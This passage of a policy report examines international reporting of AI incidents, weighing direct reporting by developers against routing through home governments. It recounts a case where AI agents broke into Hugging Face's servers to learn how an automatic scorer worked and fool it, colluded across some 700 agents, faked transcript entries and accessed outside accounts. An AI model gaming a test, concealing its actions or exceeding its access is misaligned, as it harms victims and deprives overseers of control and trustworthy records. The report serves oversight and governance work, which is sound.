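Sending the details to every country would be riskier. WHO can tell nearly 200 governments about an outbreak in confidence because knowing about a disease rarely helps anyone spread it, but details of an unpatched flaw in hospital software could help any government that runs hacking operations. The body might have to give C the technical details and tell the others only that their hospitals should expect an urgent update.

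WHO's way of protecting sources would do little for the developer. WHO can sometimes hide which doctor wrote to it, because many doctors in a city might have noticed the same unexplained deaths. But a report based on a model's logs could have come from only one company, so A would identify the developer as soon as the body asked about it. A could then punish the developer, for example by cancelling government contracts. A large company could probably survive that, as MSF survived the accusations in Guinea. An engineer who reported the break-in after the developer had decided to stay silent would be in a position more like Zaki's, and might face retaliation from both the employer and the government.

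## Checking what a developer or cloud provider says

To check the developer's report of the break-in in C, an alerting body could not search the developer's offices, seize its logs or question its engineers under oath. It could judge the report only from what the developer, the cloud provider, the hospital group and the governments chose to show it. WHO, in a similar position, asks the government concerned. Whether asking A would help depends on what is wrong with the report.

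### False alarms, omissions, understatements and accusations

A false alarm is a report of an incident that did not happen, or that AI did not cause. These are easier to catch when firms report through their home governments. A's officials can call in the engineers, look at the logs and ask the police whether a human hacker was responsible before anyone abroad hears of the report. The alerting body could ask C whether somebody had broken into the hospital group's systems, but C probably couldn't say whether the intruder was a model.

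Omissions are much harder for A to catch, partly because the developer may not know what it is leaving out. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an example. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers.

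An honest report from OpenAI on 17 July would have described OpenAI as a possible victim. If that report had gone to the US government first, officials would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. According to Fortune (2026), the FBI already had a report from Hugging Face by the time OpenAI admitted its role to Hugging Face. But the published accounts credit OpenAI's staff with making the connection.

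A government with inspection powers could in theory discover an incident that a developer knew about but didn't report, though it would need a reason to inspect. Google disclosed its model's three hacks after a newspaper, not an official, asked about them.

An understated report is accurate but leaves out facts, so the event looks smaller than it was. The developer might write that its model "briefly accessed a third-party server" and not mention the patient files. A could check such a report better than the alerting body if its law lets officials demand the logs. The EU's AI Office was able to open an investigation when it found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. But A may also want the event to look small, and if its officials copy the developer's wording into an official notice, they give the understatement a state's authority.

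Some early understatement is innocent. OpenAI revised its account of the Hugging Face breach several times, for example to add that its models had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes would be a failure of public reporting only if they were made silently. An alerting body could keep every dated version of a report, so C can see what the developer knew and when.

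The last danger is that a developer might make a false report to get a rival investigated, for example by claiming that the rival's model broke into the hospital group. None of the best-known cases of 2026 involved such a report, but outsiders often can't tell which model was responsible, so an accusation would be hard to disprove quickly. GovAI wants governments to require more reliable ways of tracing actions to the agent that took them.

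If a company accuses a competitor and both are in country A, an agency there can ask each for its logs, and the accuser risks its reputation with a regulator it deals with regularly. If the competitor is in another country, reporting through the home government may be worse than reporting directly, because officials in A may welcome an accusation against a foreign competitor and pass it on with the government's backing. The alerting body would do better to treat such an accusation as a tip and hear from the accused company before naming that company to anyone.

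### METR's investigation inside OpenAI

Independent investigators can catch errors that neither a government nor a victim would notice, if the company lets them in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the best example so far. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

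OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts recording what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The investigators also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or test the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

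The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between agents and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The investigation changed the accepted explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to their test, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This finding is useful to other developers, because moving their answer keys somewhere safer would not have been enough to protect them. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

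The investigators also described the agents' instructions in general terms. OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day, left out the exact prompt, as Forlini points out. It did cover how long OpenAI took to notice the attack, which METR had not examined.

METR's team estimated how much was missing from its data by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main channel. An alerting body could use the same method on any two sets of records that ought to match. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test could not reveal anything missing from both.

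For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set for the third visit, and the team substantially revised its report. An alerting body that accepted a developer's first batch of logs might never learn what was missing.

OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own inquiry. It also excluded the question of whether the agents had used the same channel to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

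That last exclusion would matter most to an alerting body, whose job is to warn other victims. On this point, the public had to rely on OpenAI, which said its models had broken into accounts on four services. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not name the services but promised to notify their owners.

The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out. A body that did this work regularly would want to use another company's model, if developers would let that model read their logs.

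OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the basic terms of the engagement. In return, the investigators stated on the cover that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text said so. They also admitted that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have had this concern, because they would not depend on invitations.

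GovAI proposes that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and CSET recommends that an independent agency carry them out. Either would help more than a consultant hired by the developer, because the consultant works for the company under investigation. OpenAI, for example, engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

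METR and OpenAI reached their agreement eight days after OpenAI admitted its role, and METR published five weeks after the admission. An investigation can therefore be used to check a full report, but it is far too slow to check an alert.

### Logs that nobody can secretly alter

Investigators depend on records, so a developer has to preserve them before anyone asks. To make later changes to a log detectable, the developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's file and send it to someone outside the company. Changing even one character of the file changes its fingerprint. The alerting body could hold the fingerprints without seeing the contents, and an investigator could later check whether the developer's files still matched.

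A match would show that nobody had altered the file since the developer sent the fingerprint, but not that the file was true or complete. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had faked entries in more than 7% of the transcripts that METR examined. The fakes looked like small experiments and were easy to spot. Wijk and colleagues found no subtler ones but could not rule them out. If the developer had taken a fingerprint after the entries were faked, the file would still have matched it.

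Routine repairs can also destroy evidence. OpenAI replaced a compromised internal system on 6 July, before the main attack. By OpenAI's account, the replacement erased all the messages that agents had left there, though there is no sign that the company wanted to hide anything. GovAI recommends a rule on what developers must preserve, and such a rule could require them to copy a system before repairing it.

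### What a cloud provider may disclose

The cloud provider in B has records that the developer did not write. Suppose the developer reports that the model ran for two hours on eight machines, but the provider billed the developer for forty machines over three days. The developer would have to explain the difference, even though the provider's records would not show what the model did. Those records could also help establish when things happened. METR's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover the exact time of every action with the time and computing power available.

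Agreement between the two sets of records is weaker evidence than disagreement. Agreement would support the developer's account of when and where the model ran, but the developer could still have left out the stolen files.

A cloud provider can't freely hand over its records, because customers pay it to keep their business private. The Future Society reports that confidentiality clauses typically stop companies in the AI supply chain from seeing each other's data. When something goes wrong, each company can plausibly claim that the fault lay elsewhere.

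The Hugging Face breach gives some idea of what a provider will disclose voluntarily. The agents launched the attack from a third party's application hosted by the cloud company Modal. Seetharaman, Satter and Cai (2026) reported that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed that a customer had been hacked. Modal did not name the customer in its own statement, but wrote that the customer had left the application open to the internet, that Modal's platform was intact, and that no other customer's work was affected.

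A cloud provider may be willing to describe its own systems and, in general terms, a customer's mistake. That would be enough to warn other customers with the same set-up. The provider would normally need the customer's consent or a legal order to identify the customer or hand over its records. A developer could agree in its contract with the provider to the release of a few facts after an incident, such as the number of machines, how long they ran and which outside addresses they contacted.

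Providers also have reputations to protect. Everything in Modal's statement helped to clear Modal. It may all be true, but an alerting body should not treat a provider as a neutral witness.

### What victims and governments can confirm

Victims are usually the best source on the damage. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with the help of an AI model and worked out in hours which credentials the attacker had touched and which activity was a decoy. It found no tampering with the public models on its site, but wrote, "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents".

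Evidence like this can show that a developer's report understates an incident. If the developer admits to copying ten files and the hospital group's logs show ten thousand, C knows whom to question. But the hospital has to notice the break-in first, and it may not have Hugging Face's skills. It also has an interest in blaming a highly capable AI system instead of its own weak passwords.

The alerting body should collect the victim's evidence early. Hugging Face published its first account before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so OpenAI could not have influenced that account. By late July the two companies were working together on the incident (OpenAI, 2026). Cooperation probably made their later accounts more accurate, but it also made agreement between them weaker confirmation.

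The value of a state's confirmation depends on what evidence the state can get. C can confirm the damage, B can order the cloud provider to produce records, and A can inspect the developer's logs if its law allows. If A's officials have only read the developer's report, a letter from them confirming it adds little. The report may still be true even if A declines to confirm it.

### Testing the rules for escalation

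Before any of these checks can start, someone at the developer has to decide that the event is worth reporting. Gomez and colleagues tried to write rules for deciding which incidents need an international response. They reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented break-in.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks | Who could best answer for the break-in in C |
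|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? | The developer |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, such as military use? | The alerting body |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | The developer |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? | The alerting body, if several developers report to it |
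| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic? | The hospital group and C |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require countries to work together? | The developer and C |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? | C and other affected states |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share? | The developer |

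No single participant can answer all eight, but the third criterion alone is enough to classify the break-in as needing international coordination.

The researchers then tested the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, including a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two qualified for an alert. In one, an AI agent had publicly attacked a volunteer who rejected its code, and nobody had identified the model or its operator.

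The other three did not meet the criteria. One was an alleged plot in India involving the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. Another was OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, but the criteria excluded the incident because AI had not caused the attack. Rules that cover only incidents caused by AI can therefore miss dangers that an AI company detects.

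The test is useful as a rehearsal, but it does not measure accuracy. The team that wrote the criteria also applied them, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have reached different judgements. The paper reports that two cases, involving sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, met the criteria for escalation on severity once the researchers grouped many small harms together. But it reports that neither case reached the required severity in any single category of harm, so the result seems to have depended partly on judgement. More importantly, all ten incidents were already known, so the test could not show how many incidents developers keep to themselves.

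Its findings about existing law are more persuasive because anyone can check them against the text. Gomez and Machado identify three design patterns likely to hide incidents when developers decide what to escalate.

A reporting rule can require confirmed harm. California's law requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may detect the theft but is unlikely to see what the thieves do next.

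A company could also understate harm by assessing every incident separately. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but the total harm was severe. EU rules already require financial companies to group computer failures that have the same root cause.

Some reporting rules use legal tests that engineers can't apply quickly, such as the AI Act's test of whether an incident infringed fundamental rights. The EU's financial rules use numerical thresholds instead, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

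Gomez and colleagues add a fourth pattern, which is to look only for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single day's figures would trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a baseline and reporting unusual changes from it, though only developers currently have the data to do so.

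These patterns all take effect inside the company before it chooses where to send a report, so switching to direct reporting would leave them in place. The exception is the grouping of similar incidents, which an alerting body with reports from developers in several countries could do better than any one government.

### Why a second reporter helps

The direct route prevents A from withholding the developer's report, but it doesn't help if the developer never writes one. The alerting body then needs to hear about the incident from someone else. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes reporting systems as open to users, victims and others who know of an incident, as well as companies.

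People outside the companies already do much of this work, though slowly. The Future Society finds that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. It also recommends letting employees report hazards despite any non-disclosure agreement. An engineer in A may be the only person outside the developer's management who knows why the hospital group's files were copied.

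A second reporter is most useful when it has different evidence. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew what had happened to its servers but not which model was responsible. OpenAI had that information in its logs but didn't know it. An alerting body could have sent the time of the attack and the addresses involved to every frontier developer and asked each to search its records. Hugging Face's public disclosure did some of this, and OpenAI identified the model four days later, although OpenAI's own monitoring alert may have helped more.

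A developer also has more reason to report an incident if the cloud provider or the victim may report it anyway, since staying silent risks a worse scandal later. This incentive depends on the provider or victim being free to speak. A provider that earns a large share of its income from one developer may hesitate to report that developer.

With two sources, the alerting body could even estimate how many incidents it never hears about. Epidemiologists use a similar method to count cases of disease that are missing from two incomplete lists:

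estimated total = (incidents on list 1 × incidents on list 2) ÷ incidents on both lists

Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, everyone else reports 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100. The body knows of 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither list. This method assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. In practice, a highly visible breach will probably appear on both lists, while a quiet intrusion like the one in C may appear on neither. The real number of missing incidents would therefore probably be higher than 42.

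## Objections from state sovereignty and the replies

A's government might say that the developer had no right to send the report, even if the alerting body could confirm everything in it. States sign the treaties, fund the international organisations and often take the blame when something under their control harms a neighbour. Many officials would therefore conclude that a state should speak for its own companies.

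### Who answers for the break-in

In 1941, an international tribunal held Canada responsible for damage in Washington state from the fumes of a privately owned smelter in British Columbia. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. No treaty does the same for AI, but if C wanted compensation for the hospital break-in, it might well ask A, because the developer could be hard to pursue. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, and that no one is clearly responsible when a model acts by itself. A might then have to defend itself against an account that the developer's engineers wrote and submitted before any government lawyer had seen it.

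But C could also use the hospital group's logs or a newspaper report against A, and A has no right to approve those. A state can be responsible for an event without controlling who describes it, and silence can make its position worse. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. A prompt warning from the developer could reduce the harm for which A might be held responsible.

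C is sovereign too, and the hospital group is on its territory. If A decides whether C hears about the break-in, A has a say in whether C can protect its own patients. Any home state could find itself in C's position. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* asks how closely guarding its sovereignty would help the US escape a pandemic started abroad with AI's help, or a cyberthreat that copies itself across borders.

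A still has a fair claim to see the report as soon as the alerting body does, and to send its own account. The body's rules could state that a developer's alert is not an admission by A, just as a country that acknowledges a complaint of radio interference doesn't accept responsibility for the interference. A has a better case for seeing a full report in advance than an alert, because a full report could affect a claim for compensation.

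### Military, intelligence and commercial secrets

The model's logs might show what A's armed forces had been asking it to do. A's intelligence agencies might be exploiting the same flaw elsewhere that the model used to get into the hospital group's network. Competitors could also learn from the logs how the developer trains its models. Deleting the sensitive parts might leave a report too vague for anyone to believe or act on.

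*Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) examines how international organisations obtain information like this, mainly from governments and companies that hold evidence of someone breaking international rules. Revealing the evidence can expose a rule-breaker or clear the holder's own name, but it can also harm the holder, because others change their behaviour once they see it. A government that publishes a satellite photograph shows its target what to hide, and a company that publishes its costs helps its competitors. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma and find that holders usually keep quiet.

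In one example, Germany released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia. The pictures alerted Serbian leaders, who had mass graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

Removing secrets before publication often fails as well. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal what its shipbuilders paid for inputs, saying that disclosure would hurt them commercially. The EU couldn't tell whether South Korea was protecting its companies or hiding evidence against itself. An AI developer that sent only its conclusions about the break-in would raise the same doubt.

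Carnegie and Carson's proposed solution is for the holder of sensitive information to give it to a few named staff at an international organisation. The staff store it securely and check it against other evidence, and the organisation then publishes its conclusions without the sensitive details. For this to work, the organisation needs a reputation for both security and impartial judgement.

Their best-known case is the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The US helped set up and fund the tribunal but at first refused to share intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal adopted procedures for protecting confidential evidence, American officials handed over important findings, which helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, among others.

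Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, also tested the idea with data on intelligence that governments gave the IAEA. They found that stronger protection at the agency led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The second result is harder to accept because many other things affect whether a country builds a secret nuclear plant. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that sharing intelligence is critical to checking compliance with arms control agreements, despite the risks to the agencies on both sides.

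Such protection is fairly common. The book's data cover 106 international organisations, according to the review *Briefly Noted* (2021). Carnegie and Carson report that almost half have some process for handling confidential information. The International Monetary Fund, for example, sorts sensitive banking documents into three levels of secrecy.

It is less certain how well the protection works. In a draft chapter of the book, Carnegie and Carson say that leaks were rare at the organisations they studied, but they base this partly on interviews with practitioners, who may not know about every leak or may not want to discuss those they know about. One interviewee admitted that member states expected a few countries known for cyber-espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems.

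The few governments able to break into the alerting body are also the ones best able to exploit an unrepaired flaw in hospital software. Security that keeps out only most states is therefore not enough to protect details of such a flaw, though it is enough for many other secrets. The body should hold those details as briefly as possible, and C should hear about the flaw first so that it can fix it.

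The theory also fits some reporters better than others. A cloud provider with evidence against a customer, or a developer with evidence against a rival, is in a similar position to a government with intelligence about a neighbour. The developer in A, however, would be disclosing evidence against itself. Secrecy would make reporting less risky, but the developer would still gain little from it, and on Carnegie and Carson's own account, those with no reason to disclose information stay silent. Confidential handling therefore helps a developer that is willing to report but afraid of the consequences, but it would take a legal duty to make an unwilling one report.

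In some cases, national law may prevent a developer from reporting without permission, however securely the reports are stored, and only the governments concerned can remove that obstacle. If a developer's model runs on a classified military network, secrecy law may forbid the developer to describe the incident to anyone without clearance. Export law can also apply, because sending controlled technical information to a foreign organisation can count as an export. US rules on hacking tools, as revised in 2021, exempt information that people exchange to fix a flaw or respond to a cyber incident, so they might permit a short alert. China's 2021 rules on software flaws are stricter and bar people who find a flaw from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese developer could probably tell an alerting body that a break-in had happened, but perhaps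 not how it happened.

### Accusations on unconfirmed facts

Suppose the developer reports that hackers working for another country, D, stole its model and used it against the hospital group. If the developer is wrong and the alerting body passes the report on, D will have been publicly accused without any government having made the accusation, and C might retaliate. If the developer wrongly blames its own model, customers abroad may drop A's AI companies before anyone corrects the mistake. Foreign ministries move slowly on such matters partly because accusations are hard to take back.

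The recipient of an alert can fix the vulnerability without knowing who was behind the attack, so the alert could leave that out. Karson and Koh propose a similar limit for messages between the U.S. and Chinese governments in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Their channel would carry technical facts about an incident, and neither side could use it to assign blame or trade intelligence. Attacks that clearly came from a state would be handled through other channels. The same limit would suit companies even better, since they have less standing than governments to accuse states.

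The alerting body could also mark the facts as unconfirmed and send them only to C. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations of international rules can weaken the rules, because governments learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. This is a reason to keep alerts confidential, whoever sends them.

These limits don't protect A from embarrassment over a true report. If the developer's model did break into the hospital group, A's reputation may suffer even if the alert names nobody, because few countries have frontier developers and C can guess which one was involved. But A can hardly ask C to leave its hospitals exposed to protect A's reputation. A government's judgement is also least reliable when its own reputation is at stake, as China showed when it understated its early SARS cases.

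Governments can also stop talking to each other when tensions are high. Karson and Koh write that calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a collision between military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate defence line require 48 hours' notice. These were military crises, and officials might answer more readily about a malfunctioning model. But a government that does not answer a hotline call is unlikely to pass on a developer's report.

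Staying silent about an incident can also damage diplomatic relations, since C may mistake an unexplained intrusion for an attack by A's government. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy brief, cites this risk as a reason for the United States and China to report incidents to each other.

### Companies with a diplomatic role

Very few companies train frontier models, and they could easily afford an office next door to the alerting body and staff who know its officials well, while C might have one diplomat covering all of technology. If the body relied on these companies for information, it might become reluctant to annoy them. A company might also send a frank account to a regulator that can fine it and a soothing one to an international office that can't, or tell only the office and then claim to have reported the incident.

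Part of the answer is that a firm can report facts without making policy. Seabed contractors must report serious incidents to the International Seabed Authority, but they aren't members and can't vote on its rules. An AI developer could likewise be required to report facts, such as which addresses its model contacted, without becoming a member of the international body.

But whoever supplies an organisation's information can influence what it works on. Carnegie and Carson found that governments use this power at the IAEA by giving or withholding intelligence. The US gives the agency more intelligence than any other country does, and *Briefly Noted* reports that, as a result, countries that aren't US allies, such as Iran, get closer scrutiny than allies such as Pakistan. The agency's overall picture could therefore be skewed even if all the information it receives is accurate.

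A developer could similarly report every case in which criminals misuse a rival's model but very few in which its own model escapes, and the alerting body would then spend its time on the rival. The distinction between facts and policy therefore holds only if states decide which incidents companies must report, and if victims, cloud providers and employees can report as well. It is easier to prevent a developer from choosing the friendlier audience, because if it must send A and the alerting body the same report, it gains nothing from preferring one of them.

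Sending every report through A wouldn't keep companies out of diplomacy either, because they also have influence at home. In September 2026, several leading AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence with the White House. President Trump has called it "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). C had no part in that accord. Under the policy brief's proposal for US-China reporting, governments would send the reports, but developers from both countries would still review them. A company that can persuade A's officials to withhold a report has more power over C than one that can only send its own.

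### Members who stop paying or cooperating

An alerting body would depend on its members for money, and on A in particular for access to the developer. If A objected to its companies reporting directly, it could stop paying, forbid them to take part and ignore the body's questions. The threat is realistic, since the US, which had been WHO's largest funder, left the organization in January 2026. In 2025 the US had also rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations. Its officials called them a threat to national sovereignty, although the Regulations still require WHO to consult a government before acting on an outside report.

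A dispute closer to the one over direct reporting led North Korea to leave the IAEA. In 1993, the agency asked to inspect two sites there after seeing American satellite photographs of them. North Korea refused and left the following year. By acting on information from a source other than the government concerned, the agency lost the country it most needed to inspect. Nearly all its other members stayed, however, and it went on accepting intelligence from governments.

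Deferring to members also has drawbacks. The order that began the US withdrawal from WHO cited, among other reasons, the organisation's failure to show independence from its members' political influence. More deference to governments would have strengthened that complaint. C and many other countries would also be paying for the AI body, and they would get little for their money if it heard only what A chose to tell it.

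How member states learn about direct reporting probably matters a good deal. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, criticised specialists at the IAEA for quietly changing how the agency checked countries' nuclear activities over about a decade without explaining the changes to its member states. WHO's power to use unofficial reports has a firmer basis, because governments wrote it into the Regulations in 2005. If states agree in advance that companies may report directly, an international body doesn't bypass them by accepting a company's report.

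This makes the direct route legitimate, but it also lets A refuse at the start. None of the replies to this objection shows that the US or China would agree. It is the hardest of the five to answer because no rule can make a powerful state join. The other four concern how the body should behave, and careful rules can deal with much of what they raise.

### What governments, companies and researchers have said

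The US government has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, did so at the UN Security Council in September 2025. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports the US view that the UN is the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own policies. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He also recalled Vice President J.D. Vance's attempt a year earlier to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

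In June, instead of global governance, State Department official Jacob Helberg offered other countries "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Kratsios repeated this to the Security Council that week and argued that countries should make their own rules (Anadolu Agency, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

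These statements are about who should control AI, not whether a company may send an incident report to an international body. An office that only passes on warnings would control nothing, although US officials might suspect that it would soon seek control. US officials also agreed to exchange warnings with China, so they don't object to all foreign notification.

The administration has been firmer about reports to itself. Stan reports that the leaders of its Super Intelligence Force told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". The task force called notification a national security obligation, though it named no penalties in its statement (Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It is unclear from the published accounts whether a company that has told Washington may also tell anyone abroad. Because the director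 of national intelligence chairs the task force, a cautious lawyer would probably ask the government before the company did so.

China has been friendlier to the UN. "We support the U.N. playing a central role in AI governance," its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said in September 2025, as quoted in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. These statements don't show whether Beijing would let a Chinese developer report to a UN body without permission. Governments run the UN, so a country can support a central role for it and still want every report to pass through a ministry.

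Countries without frontier developers have the most to gain from warnings, and several have called for common rules. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, asked the General Assembly in September 2026 for regulation of AI and large technology companies. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, helped lead talks on safe AI at a UN meeting of 170 countries in Geneva that July. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026) calls for clear monitoring and reporting of incidents after a model's release, but doesn't say who should report to whom. Singapore has gone further than most with its proposed pilot, but it also left developers' role open.

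UN officials have been careful about sovereignty. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in 2025 that regulation stays "in sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN would provide places for governments to cooperate. António Guterres, the secretary-general, said in September 2026 that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks. His appeal to countries fits reporting through home governments, but he was speaking to heads of state, so he would naturally address countries.

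No frontier developer seems to have said publicly which route it prefers. Altman's request to the Security Council for common standards on rapid reporting doesn't show which route OpenAI prefers, and neither does OpenAI's report to the EU, which it may have been legally required to send. Anthropic reported its model's visa applications to the US government, but that government was also the victim, so the report may not reflect a general preference.

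Among researchers, the clearest support for going through governments comes from proposals for a channel between the US and China. Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would have the State Department run the US side with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests new models under agreements with the big US developers. China's foreign ministry could work with its internet regulator in the same way. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels disrupt military channels more easily. They also want messages to reach technical experts without going up the political chain first, so they share the worry about slow clearance but would address it within government.

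They also admit that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, so a government might have little to pass on. Their reasons for including only two countries, such as easier coordination, don't apply to a body meant to warn everyone. Their argument supports one useful channel but leaves open whether developers should have another.

The policy brief would likewise use national AI institutes, with an international institute eventually taking over the coordination. Reports would be due within 48 hours of an incident, and the threshold is low, including any loss above $200,000. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also builds on national institutes, proposing a network of them that could halt dangerous development. But it mainly covers audits before a model causes harm, and supporting its treaty wouldn't commit anyone to a view on incident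 reports.

All three proposals need institutes that can pass on bad news. The American one, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, looks less independent than it did. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It may still do good technical work, but if a developer told it about a break-in abroad, the White House could well have a say in whether the hospital was told.

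## Designs that combine the two routes

A government that dislikes developers reporting directly to an international body may object less if it gets the same report. Developers can use both routes, provided the rules settle who is told first and whether the home government can block the report to the international body. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| Design | What the home state receives | What the alerting body receives | Who can block the report |
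|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous report | The alert, as soon as the developer sends it | The same alert at the same time | Nobody, once the developer has sent it |
| Advance permission | A copy, if the permission requires one | The alert, for the kinds of incident that the permission covers | The home state, by refusing or withdrawing permission beforehand |
| Short hold | The alert, with a fixed time to object | The alert, when that time runs out | The home state, by objecting in time |
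| Fallback | The alert, with a deadline for passing it on | The home state's notice, or the developer's alert if the deadline passes | The home state, if it can find a reply that counts as acting |

Nobody runs a worldwide system like this for AI incidents, but the EU runs similar ones for insecure products and for crime.

### One report to both at once

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software, comes closest to simultaneous reporting. Manufacturers must report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that a malicious actor has already used, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The duty began on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting platform opened, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer files one notification on the platform. The cybersecurity response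 team of the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base can read it, and ENISA can normally read it at the same time.

The Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, separates alerts from full reports. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due a month later for an incident, or 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability. The national team must pass each notification "without delay" to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is on sale.

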